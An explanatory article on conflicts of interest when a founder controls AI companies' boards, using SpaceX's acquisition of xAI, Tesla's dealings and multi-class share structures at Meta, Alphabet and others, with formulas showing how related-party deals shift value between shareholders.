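# Conflicts of interest when a founder controls an AI company's board and directs related-party deals

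## What the conflict is and who bears it

In company law, a conflict of interest arises when a person who makes decisions for a company stands to gain from them in some other capacity. The conflict is plainest when a founder controls both parties to a deal. In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, the AI company he had founded three years earlier. Musk was chief executive of both (Gerut, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026). He had also held most of the votes in each, as SpaceX later disclosed in its prospectus for selling shares to the public (*Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters (*SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*, 2026). SpaceX paid in its own shares, so a higher valuation of xAI would have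 left SpaceX's other owners with a smaller part of the merged company, and a lower one would have left xAI's other owners with less.

### Shares, directors and duties

A share usually gives its owner a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Shareholders vote to elect the board of directors and to approve a few major decisions, such as most mergers. The board sets the company's direction and appoints the officers, such as the chief executive and finance chief, who run the business day to day.

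A shareholder's share of the votes can differ from their share of the company. Musk owns about 45% of SpaceX but controls more than 80% of its votes, while at Tesla, the listed carmaker he also runs, he controls only about a fifth of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A controlling shareholder is one who can decide shareholder votes or who in practice directs the company. Outside shareholders are those with no tie to that person. Lawyers often call them the minority, which can mislead because people other than Musk own more than half of SpaceX.

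Directors and officers owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and give decisions proper attention, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to decide for the benefit of the company and its shareholders rather than themselves. A director who approves a new factory after skimming a two-page memo may have failed in his duty of care. If he approves it because his brother owns the land, he has a loyalty problem even if he read the memo closely. Courts are far more forgiving of failures of care. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted properly and rarely second-guess an honest decision that turned out badly, but a personal stake in the outcome can remove that presumption. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, also imposes a duty of loyalty on controlling shareholders, though some other states do not go as far.

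An American company may incorporate in one state and operate in another. The law of the state of incorporation governs directors' duties and what shareholders can do about a breach. Federal securities law and stock exchange rules also apply. SpaceX incorporated in Delaware in 2002 and converted to a Texas corporation in February 2024. Texas allows a company to refuse derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, from anyone holding less than 3% of the shares, and SpaceX has adopted that limit, as Ervine (2026) noted in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*. A 3% holding in SpaceX costs tens of billions of dollars.

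### Careless managers and self-interested controllers

Much of corporate governance is meant to stop managers from serving themselves at the owners' expense. When a company has a million small shareholders, none of them has much reason to study its accounts closely, so the officers can neglect their work, overpay themselves or buy other companies just to make their own bigger. The usual remedy is a board of directors who do not work for the chief executive and whom the shareholders can replace.

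A controlling shareholder partly solves this problem. A founder with most of his fortune in one company has a strong incentive to watch its costs and its managers, and SpaceX makes this argument to investors about Musk's stake. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, campaigns for one vote per share, but even it acknowledged in its letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value".

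But control brings a different problem, because the controller can gain at the other owners' expense. Suppose a founder owns 45% of one company and 80% of another, and the first buys the second for cash. If the buyer pays one dollar too much, the founder loses 45 cents as an owner of the buyer and gains 80 cents as an owner of the acquired company, for a net gain of 35 cents. The buyer's other shareholders lose 55 cents, and the acquired company's other shareholders gain 20 cents. This conflict can arise even when the founder is hardworking and careful.

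The temptation grows as the founder's stake in the buyer shrinks. If he owns 10% of the buyer instead of 45%, the same overpaid dollar leaves him 70 cents ahead. The gap between his votes and his ownership therefore matters a great deal, as does whether it can widen. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026), Musk could sell any fraction of his SpaceX stake without weakening his control of the company. SpaceX warns more mildly in its prospectus that he may have less incentive to help it succeed if he sells most of his shares. For now this remains a risk, because Musk agreed not to sell for 366 days after the June 2026 offering.

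Board oversight is less effective against a controlling founder than against careless managers, because the founder picks the board. At SpaceX, Musk owns nearly all of the share class that elects a majority of the directors, and his majority of the total vote decides the remaining seats. A director who blocks a deal he wants can lose her seat, because outside shareholders cannot outvote him. A controller may never need to remove a director, since he can choose people who already trust his judgment.

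Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, shows how close such ties can be. Fortune (2026) reported that he lent Musk $1 million when Tesla was near bankruptcy and that the two have been best friends ever since. He has sat on the boards of five Musk companies, including eight years as Tesla's lead independent director, a role meant to counterbalance management. None of this proves that he has ever put Musk's interests ahead of a company's. He also has a strong financial interest in SpaceX's share price, since before the offering the company listed him as the beneficial owner of 7.3% of its ordinary one-vote shares. But an outside shareholder has no practical way to tell whether the friendship or the share price matters more to him at any given time.

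Still, founders do not always get their way. Musk said in October 2026 that combining Tesla and SpaceX was "a good idea". Each company appointed a special committee of directors with no stake in the deal and left Musk off it. The companies ended the talks on December 7 because the committees could not agree on terms, including what each business was worth. The deal also needed the support of a majority of all outstanding Tesla shares, and Musk did not have enough votes to secure that himself. He has much more power at SpaceX, so the episode is better evidence about Tesla than about companies where the founder holds most of the votes.

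### Why AI companies are exposed

Family firms and property groups have long had the same problem, but AI companies are unusually exposed to it, first because they need so much money. SpaceX's accounts, restated to include xAI and the social network X for earlier years, show that in 2025 its operations brought in $6.8 billion in cash while it spent $20.7 billion on property and equipment, nearly five times what it had spent in 2023. It raised $18.8 billion by selling stock and $16.1 billion through debt and other financing. It also expects its AI computing investments to take several years to produce sustained positive earnings. A company in that position is always looking for capital, and a founder who runs another company with spare cash can turn to it for funding. In January 2026, Tesla disclosed that it had put $2 billion into xAI.

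An AI company's resources can also move to another company less visibly than a car plant, which would have to be sold. A place in the queue for chips, a licence to use data, a team of engineers or a block of computing time can move by contract, or by a decision about who works on what. SpaceX and Tesla are already collaborating on two projects, Macrohard and Terafab, but had not finalized the financial terms or the intellectual property rights when SpaceX filed its prospectus in June 2026. Until they do, outside shareholders of either company cannot tell whether they are subsidizing the other. The companies also share Musk's attention, and SpaceX warns investors that he does not give it his full time.

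Some of these exchanges are easier to check than others. Gerut reported that Tesla sold xAI $430 million of Megapacks, its large industrial batteries, in 2025, and that they cost Tesla $285 million. Tesla also sells Megapacks to other customers, so an auditor can compare prices. An engineer's idea or an early look at another company's data has no such price to compare. SpaceX states that its own commercial agreements with Tesla are on terms at least as good for SpaceX as an unrelated company would offer. Its description of xAI's purchases from Tesla, which were more than three times as large in 2025, includes no such assurance.

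Insiders other than the founder may also have an interest in computing contracts, which can be enormous. Subsidiaries of xAI lease computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm that Gracias founded and runs, under three agreements with total payments of about $20.2 billion. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Even a small error in the price of leases this large would be worth a great deal to one side, though their size does not make them bad deals, since xAI needed the equipment and someone had to finance it.

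The conflict can also affect new business opportunities. The corporate opportunity doctrine normally requires a director or officer to offer the company an opportunity that belongs to it before taking it personally. SpaceX's charter waives part of this protection, as both Texas and Delaware permit, and the company tells investors that Musk may direct opportunities to his other businesses. In a field where a new product may suit a carmaker, a chatbot developer or a satellite operator about equally well, the founder's choice of which company gets it can be worth more than any contract between the companies.

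Lastly, nobody knows what a young AI company is worth. SpaceX itself describes the commercial value of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, as "largely unproven". A valuation therefore rests on forecasts, and two honest appraisers can differ by tens of billions of dollars. Sales are also weaker evidence of value when the customers are related companies. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI's revenue as scant compared with SpaceX's and noted that much of it came from Musk's other businesses.

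### Who stands to lose

Public shareholders are the largest group at risk. Many are future pensioners who did not choose the stock themselves but hold it through their funds. The Council of Institutional Investors' members include public pension funds with more than 15 million participants. If a fund owns shares in both companies, its gain on one offsets its loss on the other only if it owns the same percentage of each. In the example above, a fund holding a tenth of the outside shares of both companies would lose 5.5 cents on the buyer and get back 2 cents on the seller, with most of the rest going to the founder.

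Private investors, who buy into a company before it lists on an exchange, often negotiate rights to information or a veto over certain deals. Without such terms, they can be worse off than public shareholders because they have no market price to compare with the deal price and may have no easy way to sell.

Employees paid in stock are investors too, though they seldom have as much bargaining power as private investors. SpaceX, including xAI and X, recorded $1.9 billion of share-based pay in 2025, up from $0.8 billion in 2024. An engineer with most of her savings in her employer's shares loses money as an owner if the company makes a bad deal, and she might also lose her job if it then cuts staff.

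The fullest recent record comes from Musk's companies, mainly SpaceX and Tesla. Sam Altman's outside investments raise related questions at OpenAI, where he is chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. Oracle bought a business in which its founder, Larry Ellison, had a large stake. WeWork, which rented out office space and was never an AI company, had the same kind of conflict when it leased buildings from its co-founder, Adam Neumann.

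### When a related-party deal helps everyone

A related-party deal is a transaction between a company and one of its directors, officers or large holders, or a business in which such a person has an interest. Some of these deals are the best available. Companies under one founder know each other's products, can settle terms quickly and may share secrets that they would keep from outsiders. Musk's main argument for combining xAI with SpaceX was that AI will need solar-powered data centers in orbit, and SpaceX has the rockets to put them there. Gerut called the idea unproven and largely theoretical. Putting Grok, xAI's chatbot, into Tesla's cars was a clearer and more immediate use, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that a Tesla investment in xAI still involved a conflict of interest.

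Tesla's shareholders have gained from that investment, at least on paper. By May 2026 Tesla held 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, worth about $2.56 billion at the $135 offering price, against the $2 billion it had put into xAI. The gain does not show whether Tesla paid a fair price in January, since a buyer can overpay and still profit by luck. Shareholders had also not approved the idea. *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (Occhino, 2026) explains that a nonbinding proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI failed in November 2025 because Tesla counts abstentions as votes against.

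Share prices are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Tesla's stock fell more than 11% on the morning the merger talks ended, so some investors had expected to gain from a deal. But part of that expected gain was a premium that SpaceX's shareholders would have paid for. SpaceX's shares rose by as much as 3.5% that day and then fell about 2%, which is weak evidence of whether the two companies would have been worth more together.

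Reviewers can examine the price at the time and how the parties reached it, including who negotiated for the outside shareholders, what they knew, and whether they could refuse. Musk took a small step towards this in July 2024, when he asked X users whether Tesla should invest $5 billion in xAI if several credible outside investors set the valuation. That condition would have been a real check on the price, but the poll was a very weak check on the process because few of the nearly one million respondents were likely to own Tesla shares. Delaware's strictest standard of review, entire fairness, covers both price and process and usually requires the defendants to prove that both were fair.

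## How a founder keeps control of the board

Most listed companies have one class of shares, each with one vote. When such a company sells new shares to raise money, its founder's share of the votes falls at the same rate as their ownership. An AI company needs so much money that outside investors could soon outvote its founder. Multi-class shares prevent this by letting the founder keep shares that have more votes but the same claim on profits as the others. Founders can strengthen their control with a class of shares that elects its own directors, protection against removal, non-voting stock for raising money, and the right to vote shares they have not yet earned. SpaceX's charter and pay awards provide for all of these.

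### How few shares a majority takes

Suppose the public's shares have one vote each and the founder's have k votes each. The founder owns all the high-vote shares and nothing else, and they make up a fraction h of all the company's shares. He then has kh votes for every 1 − h votes in other hands, so he has a majority when

kh > 1 − h, or h > 1/(k + 1).

A founder's shares usually carry ten votes each, while other shares carry one. At that ratio, a founder who owns just over 1/11 of the company, or about 9.1%, can outvote all other shareholders combined. If the founder's shares carry 20 votes each, about 4.8% is enough.

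Non-voting stock lowers the threshold further. If a fraction n of all shares have no vote, the founder has to outvote only the holders of the rest, so he needs (1 − n)/(k + 1) of all shares. If his shares carry ten votes each and half of all shares are non-voting, he needs about 4.5%. The company can also pay staff or buy other businesses with non-voting shares without reducing the founder's share of the vote. The threshold rises if other people also own high-vote shares.

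### SpaceX's share structure

SpaceX sold Class A shares, which have one vote each, to the public. Class B shares have ten votes each. SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus lists Musk as holding 849 million Class A shares (11.3% of the class) and 5.57 billion Class B shares (93.6%) after the offering. These shares give him about 56.5 billion of the 67 billion total votes, or 84.4%.

The cover of the same document gives 82.4%. A little under half of the difference comes from 350 million Class B shares that Musk can acquire by exercising options, which the table includes and the cover leaves out. The rest arises because the cover uses share counts from March 31 and the table uses counts from May 1, when other people held fewer Class B shares. SpaceX (2026) later announced that the underwriters had exercised in full their option to buy more Class A shares, which lowers the cover's figure to 82.3%.

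Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion unvested Class B shares, which he has not yet earned. One billion will vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values up to $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million also depend on market values, and on data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing power a year. The unvested shares may never make Musk any money, but they carry 13 billion votes, compared with 7.4 billion for all the Class A shares. Without them he would have about 78% of the votes.

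Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight. The initial five were Musk, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell, Gracias, Donald Harrison and Luke Nosek. The two classes vote together on the other three seats.

The separate right to elect five directors becomes important if Musk, who now has more than 80% of the votes, sells shares. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when sold, which shrinks the class and gives the buyer only one vote per share. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Based on the share counts on the cover, other people own about 477 million Class B shares. Musk would need roughly 12% of the company to keep a majority of all votes, but he could keep choosing most of the board with less than 4%, because he would only need more Class B shares than everyone else combined.

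SpaceX warns that another holder could take control of the board if Musk gave up his majority of Class B, so the Harvard forum's statement that he could sell any fraction of his stake without weakening his control is slightly too strong. But he could sell every vested share he owns and still have 73% of the class through his unvested shares. Those awards require him to stay employed at SpaceX, and he has a good deal of control over that too.

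An ordinary board can dismiss a chief executive by majority vote. At SpaceX, only a vote of Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. If any Class B directors turned against him, he could replace them by written consent, without calling a meeting or giving notice. Class B shareholders must also approve certain mergers and any change to their own rights.

The California pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State objected to the plan before the offering. In a letter reported by Tully (2026) in *‘It’s crazy’*, they pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself. They called the plan "the most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. markets" at such a scale.

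SpaceX also has a class of non-voting shares, Class C, which it used to pay employees before it went public. The offering converted the existing Class C shares into Class A, but the charter allows the company to issue up to 10 billion more. SpaceX could use them to buy another company without reducing Musk's share of the votes. Nasdaq requires a shareholder vote on some very large issuances of shares, but Musk would decide that vote. His majority also makes SpaceX a controlled company, which is allowed to skip some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors.

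### Meta, Alphabet and other AI companies

Founders of other large AI companies also have far more votes than shares. The figures below for Meta, Alphabet and Oracle are approximate and come from their 2025 filings. Those for Musk's companies are from June 2026. Musk's stake in SpaceX is 46%, including unvested shares, based on the share counts on the prospectus cover, though press reports usually put it at 45%.

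| Company | Founder | Share of company | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 46% | 82% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 14% | 61% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 6% | 52% |
| Oracle | Larry Ellison | 41% | 41% |
| Tesla | Elon Musk | 20% | 20% |

Meta has a class of shares that carry ten votes each, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them. In 2016 the company proposed adding a class of non-voting shares, but it dropped the plan after shareholders sued.

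Alphabet, Google's parent company, has non-voting shares, which make up about 45% of the total. By the formula above, its founders need only about 5% of the company for a majority of the votes, rather than 9.1%. Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but can still decide any shareholder vote if they vote together.

Palantir sells data analysis and AI software. Its three founders have a special class of shares whose votes adjust automatically so that together they can hold 49.999999% of the total vote. Other shareholders would have to be almost unanimous to defeat them. The founders keep this voting power as long as they and their affiliates own at least 100 million shares, which is less than 5% of the company.

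Oracle has one class of shares, so Ellison's voting power comes from owning about two-fifths of the company. He bears much more of the loss from a bad decision than Zuckerberg does at Meta, although he too could gain from a deal between Oracle and another company in which he owned a larger stake.

A class of shares that elects directors can limit a founder's control as well as protect it, depending on who owns the shares. Anthropic, for example, gave a special class of shares to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and designed the shares so that the trust would eventually choose a majority of the board.

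### Control without a majority at Tesla

Tesla has one vote per share, and Musk is well short of a majority. His *Schedule 13G* (2026), a disclosure form for large shareholders, reports 699.6 million shares, or 19.9%. They include 286.4 million restricted shares from his 2018 pay award, which he can vote even though they have not vested. Without them he would have about 12.8%.

Elon Musk has not yet earned the 423.7 million shares in his 2025 Tesla pay award. For now, Tesla's corporate secretary votes them in the same proportions as other shareholders vote theirs, so they add little to his influence. If he gained the right to vote all of them and nothing else changed, he would have about 28% of the votes.

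A founder who votes a fifth of a company's shares casts more than a fifth of the votes, because many shareholders don't vote. In the November 2025 vote on investing in xAI, 1.06 billion shares voted in favor, 916 million voted against and 473 million abstained, according to Occhino. Together, these made up about 74% of the 3.3 billion outstanding shares listed by Glass Lewis (2025), which advises investors on how to vote. At that turnout, someone with 19.9% of the shares can win an ordinary vote with the support of less than a third of the other shares taking part.

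The abandoned merger with SpaceX would have been harder to pass because it required a majority of all shares, so not voting would have had the same effect as voting against it. At the same turnout, Musk would have needed support from about 56% of the other shares voted. His influence at Tesla therefore depends heavily on the voting rule, which hardly matters at SpaceX.

Tesla also has many individual shareholders, a good number of whom bought the stock because they believe in Musk. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, had cleared a Tesla program that automatically votes individuals' shares as the board recommends. Joining is voluntary, and people who trust the board may reasonably want to skip the trouble of voting. But the program turns shares that might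 have gone unvoted into support for management, which would especially help in a vote that needs a majority of all outstanding shares.

Replacing Tesla's board takes time. Only three of its nine directors were up for election in December 2026, according to Tesla's *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026). They were Musk, the chair Robyn Denholm and JB Straubel, a co-founder. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reported that Denholm won a term lasting until 2029. Opponents who won all three seats would have to win again the following year to gain a majority.

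The New York State Common Retirement Fund (2025) argued that this board had failed to provide independent oversight. Other shareholders have proposed electing every director annually. One such proposal won 53% of the vote at Tesla, according to a later proposal published by PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment. Tesla kept its three-year terms anyway.

Personal ties may also make directors less willing to risk a public fight with Musk. His brother Kimbal sits on the board, and Ira Ehrenpreis is a director of both Tesla and SpaceX. Such ties do not prevent every disagreement, as the Tesla committee led by Denholm failed to reach terms with SpaceX.

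A founder can also threaten to take his work elsewhere. In January 2024, when he already had xAI, Elon Musk said he would prefer to build AI and robotics products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. In 2025, Tesla's board offered him the CEO Performance Award. Robyn Denholm, Tesla's chair, said then that "it is about voting influence", in an interview that Tesla filed with the SEC. The interviewer said she had acknowledged a very real risk that Musk would leave if shareholders voted no. Shareholders approved the award with 77% of the vote, according to PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*. Musk could vote his own shares, but most of the other votes were also in favor.

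That result may mean shareholders freely decided that Musk was worth the price, as they might with any valuable executive. But few executives can credibly threaten to build a company's most promising product at another company they control, and even a director who cares only about outside shareholders might give in to that threat. Courts have struggled with the same problem. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Musk had controlled Tesla when it set his 2018 pay, although he had only about 22% of the votes, and a higher court later restored the award.

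### What studies of multi-class companies have found

*Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, covers American companies with two or more share classes between 1995 and 2002. These were about 6% of listed companies, and their insiders had on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the shares. The paper found that companies' market value was higher relative to the value of their assets when insiders owned more of the shares, and lower when insiders had more of the votes.

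This could mean that excess votes reduce a company's value, or that founders of weaker companies are more eager to keep control. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers used facts from around the time of listing that predict a multi-class structure but should not directly affect later performance, such as whether the company was named after a person. The resulting estimates were similar in size but less statistically certain, so the study is stronger evidence of a correlation than of a cause.

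Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied how companies lose value in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), using American companies whose insiders held about two-thirds of the votes and two-fifths of the shares. As the gap between votes and ownership widened, chief executives received more pay, investors valued each dollar of company cash less, and acquisitions that reduced shareholder value became more common. These findings are directly relevant to a founder who can make one of his companies buy another, though most of the acquisitions in the study were not between companies with the same controller.

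The gaps at today's AI companies are larger than the averages in these studies, which were about 20 percentage points in the first and somewhat more in the second. The gap is about 36 points at SpaceX, 47 at Meta and 46 at Alphabet. These larger gaps don't necessarily mean larger losses, because few companies in the older samples resembled Meta and Alphabet, which have been among the most successful companies in history.

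A company's age also seems to matter. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compares multi-class and similar single-class companies that went public in the United States between 1980 and 2015. Investors initially valued the multi-class companies more highly on average, but this premium disappeared six to nine years after listing. The gap between the controllers' votes and their ownership also tended to grow over time.

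Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported a similar pattern in his speech *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018). Of the 157 multi-class companies he examined, 71 had set an expiry date or other end point for their extra votes and 86 had not. The two groups had similar valuations at first, but seven or more years after listing, the companies with permanent control traded at a substantial discount. Companies do not choose expiry dates at random, so part of the discount may reflect the kind of founder who refuses one.

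Dhruv Aggarwal and colleagues found in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2022) that founders had driven the growth in multi-class listings. Founders with more bargaining power kept more control and were less likely to accept an expiry date on it. Their bargaining power had grown partly because private investors had become more willing to fund them. SpaceX fits this pattern. Joseph Lucoski, a securities lawyer, told Tully that exchanges and regulators would never accept terms as one-sided as SpaceX's from a small growth company.

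All of these studies rely largely on market prices, which do not show directly who lost money. If investors expect a founder to take advantage of them, they can pay less for the shares at the start, so the founder bears much of the cost. Outside shareholders lose most when the founder behaves worse than they expected when they bought.

### Founder vision and expiry dates

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani set out a well-known defense of founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may see value in a plan that he cannot prove to investors, because they lack his knowledge or disagree with him. If they can replace him whenever the plan looks bad, they may remove him just before it succeeds. Control lets him carry out the plan, and if he is right, the other shareholders gain in proportion to their shares.

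This is a good argument in fields like AI, where a company may spend billions of dollars on a model years before it earns anything. It also explains why investors might knowingly buy shares with few votes. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Musk would control the company, and many of those who bought the stock probably wanted him to.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that a founder's control may be valuable at first but argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that it should not last indefinitely. A brilliant founder may become a poor leader as he ages or as the industry changes. They cite Sumner Redstone, who had about 80% of the votes at the media company Viacom in his nineties, while people close to him fought in court over his mental capacity. SpaceX's Class B shares can keep their extra votes when they pass to family members, who may lack Musk's abilities.

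Shareholders also cannot rely on a founder to give up control when it stops being useful. Suppose that ending a founder's control would make a $100 billion company worth $10 billion more. If he owns 10% of it, he gains only $1 billion. He will refuse if control is worth $2 billion to him, perhaps because it lets him choose who gets the company's contracts, even though the other shareholders would miss out on $9 billion. His reason to agree weakens as his stake shrinks.

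Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders with no tie to the controller vote to extend them. A founder who still had their confidence could stay in control. After a decade or more, these shareholders would have a long record to judge, which they do not have when the company lists. That would help with the problem Goshen and Hamdani raise, that investors may be unable to recognize a good plan before it pays off. An expiry date might tempt a founder to take what he can before it arrives, so the company would still need checks on related-party deals.

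The two sides disagree more about founder control than about related-party deals. Goshen and Hamdani would let the founder make business decisions without interference but have courts protect other shareholders when he deals with the company for his own benefit. This distinction is hard to apply when one transaction is both. Musk presented SpaceX's purchase of xAI as a step towards data centers in orbit, the kind of unproven vision Goshen and Hamdani want to protect, but he was also on both sides of the sale. A court could leave the decision to enter the AI business alone and still review whether $250 billion was a fair price.

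The worse courts are at answering that sort of question, the stronger the case for an expiry date seems. SpaceX's charter sets no expiry date for Class B's right to elect most of the board, which lasts as long as any Class B share exists. Adding one would change Class B's rights, so it would need Musk's consent.

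## How a deal between a founder's companies moves value

A founder who controls two companies can make one overpay the other, but this makes his shares worth more overall only if he owns a larger percentage of the company that receives the money. The earlier example, in which he owned 45% of the buyer and 80% of the seller, is one case of a general formula.

### Overpaying in cash

Suppose the founder owns a fraction a of company A and a fraction b of company B. A buys something from B and pays T too much for it. Then

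- the founder gains (b − a)T,
- A's other holders lose (1 − a)T, and
- B's other holders gain (1 − b)T.

When one of a founder's companies overpays another, the shareholders' gains and losses add up to zero. If the founder owns 20% of company A and 45% of company B, and A overpays B by $1 billion, the founder gains a net $250 million. B's other shareholders gain $550 million, and A's other shareholders lose $800 million. A's other shareholders lose $3.20 for every dollar the founder gains, because most of their loss goes to B's other shareholders.

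If a founder owns the same fraction of two companies, A and B, the price of a deal between them doesn't affect his wealth, though a wrong price still moves money between the other shareholders of A and those of B. If he owns a larger fraction of A than of B, he gains when A pays B too little. Musk owns a larger fraction of SpaceX than of Tesla, so he has a financial reason to favor SpaceX in any deal between them, whichever company is the buyer.

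Some of the value may be lost in the transfer, for example to taxes or because B has less use for an asset than A did. If B gains only r dollars for each dollar A loses, the founder gains (rb − a)T, which is positive when r is greater than a/b. With stakes of 20% in A and 45% in B, he profits if B gains more than about 44 cents for each dollar A loses, even though such a deal could leave the two companies together much poorer. With stakes of 40% in A and 45% in B, B would have to gain more than about 89 cents.

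A can overpay and still end up better off than with no deal. Suppose the purchase would have made A $3 billion richer at a fair price, but A overpays by $1 billion. A is still $2 billion richer, and its other holders gain $1.6 billion instead of $2.4 billion. The founder can truthfully say that the deal helped them, even though the overpayment cost them $800 million.

The formula counts only the value of a founder's shares, but he may also care about keeping control. In *All in the Family*, a presentation for the valuation firm Mercer Capital, Jeff Davis (2026) calculated that a merger of Tesla and SpaceX would leave Musk with less than half the votes if Tesla's holders received more than about 57% of the combined company. That would give Musk a reason to want a low valuation for Tesla even if he owned the same fraction of each company. Davis thought this concern might not be decisive, because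 SpaceX's Class B shares elect most of the board anyway.

### Paying in shares

When A buys B with its own shares, the exchange ratio, meaning the number of A's shares given for each share of B, determines who gains. Suppose A is worth u and B is really worth v, but the terms of the merger value B at w. B's holders receive a fraction w/(u + w) of a merged company that is really worth u + v. Their gain is therefore

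w(u + v)/(u + w) − v,

which simplifies to u(w − v)/(u + w).

SpaceX's purchase of xAI valued SpaceX at $1,000 billion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received 250/1,250, or 20%, of the merged company. Suppose xAI was really worth $150 billion, a figure invented for illustration. The merged company would then have been worth $1,150 billion, and the xAI shareholders' 20% would have been worth $230 billion, which is $80 billion more than they gave up.

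The terms would have overvalued xAI by $100 billion, but only $80 billion would have moved to xAI's former holders, because they own a fifth of the merged company and so bear a fifth of the overvaluation. If xAI had been worth $350 billion, its holders would have lost $80 billion by the same formula. A founder's gain again depends on the difference between his stakes in the two companies. With 20% of the buyer and 45% of the acquired company, he would gain $20 billion from an $80 billion transfer. With equal stakes, he would gain nothing.

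In a stock merger, only the companies' relative valuation affects how value is split between their shareholders. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which gave xAI's shareholders 20% of the combined company. If SpaceX had really been worth $600 billion and xAI $150 billion, both valuations would have been far too high, but neither group would have gained at the other's expense, since 20% of $750 billion is $150 billion. Critics who argue that $250 billion was too much for xAI therefore also need to consider whether $1 trillion was too much for SpaceX.

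### Contracts, loans, staff and rescues

Economists use the word tunneling for the transfer of value out of a company to the person who controls it. Simon Johnson and colleagues, who popularized the term in 2000, used court cases from France, Belgium and Italy to show that it can be legal. In one French case, a family that controlled a company set up a second company, which the family alone owned, to build a warehouse and rent it to the first. Minority shareholders sued and lost, partly because the first company had a real use for the warehouse.

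**Leases and supply contracts.** Gandhi and Olenski (2024), in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, described a similar arrangement in Illinois, where a nursing home typically sold its building to a company with the same owners and then rented it back. The nursing home's yearly property costs rose by an average of $1,744 per bed, or about 42% of the usual cost, though it was still using the same building. The related company also typically bought the building at a large discount, so the owners moved value out of the nursing home through both the sale and the rent.

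An AI company could overpay for computing in the same way. If it rents 100,000 chips around the clock at $3.00 an hour each when other suppliers charge $2.50, it overpays by $438 million a year.

A loan moves value when the interest rate is too low or too high for the risk. *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, by Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, gives the related example of Kalyani Steels, an Indian company that had put more than two-thirds of its net worth into other companies in its group and earned less than 1% on those investments. People suspected that the investments were a way to take profits out of the company.

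A guarantee is easier to overlook because no money changes hands at first. Suppose B can borrow $10 billion at 6% if A guarantees the debt, but would have to pay 9% without the guarantee. The guarantee saves B $300 million a year. If A charges nothing, its shareholders bear the risk of B's failure for free.

**Diverted opportunities.** When a founder gives a new product to B instead of A, nothing leaves A's accounts. If he owns 20% of A and 45% of B, he gains as long as the product is worth more than 44% of what it would have been worth at A. He may therefore give it to B even when A is better suited to build it.

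If A lends B fifty engineers for six months, A may finish one of its own products late, and the delay could cost A far more than B pays in wages for the engineers. The exchange would still look fair on paper, because A's accounts would not show the loss as a cost of helping B.

**Rescues.** When a company is close to failing, its lenders can capture much of the money another company puts into it. Suppose B owes $10 billion and its assets are worth $7 billion. If A gives it $4 billion and gets nothing in return, the first $3 billion covers the lenders' shortfall and only $1 billion benefits B's shareholders. A founder with the same stakes, 20% of A and 45% of B, would lose $350 million on his shares. He might still want the rescue if he had lent B money himself, or if B's failure would make investors less willing to fund his other companies.

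A rescue can also be mutual insurance, in which A helps B now and B helps A later. The arrangement has value for A's outside holders only if A is reasonably likely to need the help and B is likely to be able to give it. According to Davis, Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar panel company that Musk chaired, may have saved SolarCity from imminent insolvency. Musk won the shareholder lawsuit over that deal.

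### Why private AI companies are hard to value

All these calculations depend on knowing what is being traded is worth. An appraiser can value computing time or a building by looking at what other customers pay. A private AI company has no market price. The nearest substitute is the price in its latest funding round, and a few investors buying a small stake can set that price.

By Davis's figures, xAI was worth $24 billion after a funding round in May 2024. After it merged with X, its value reached $105 billion in June 2025 and $200 billion in September 2025. The September investors put in $5 billion for only about 2.5% of the company. Such investors often receive shares that let them recover their money first if the company is sold cheaply, so multiplying the price of those shares by the total number of shares can overstate what the other shares are worth.

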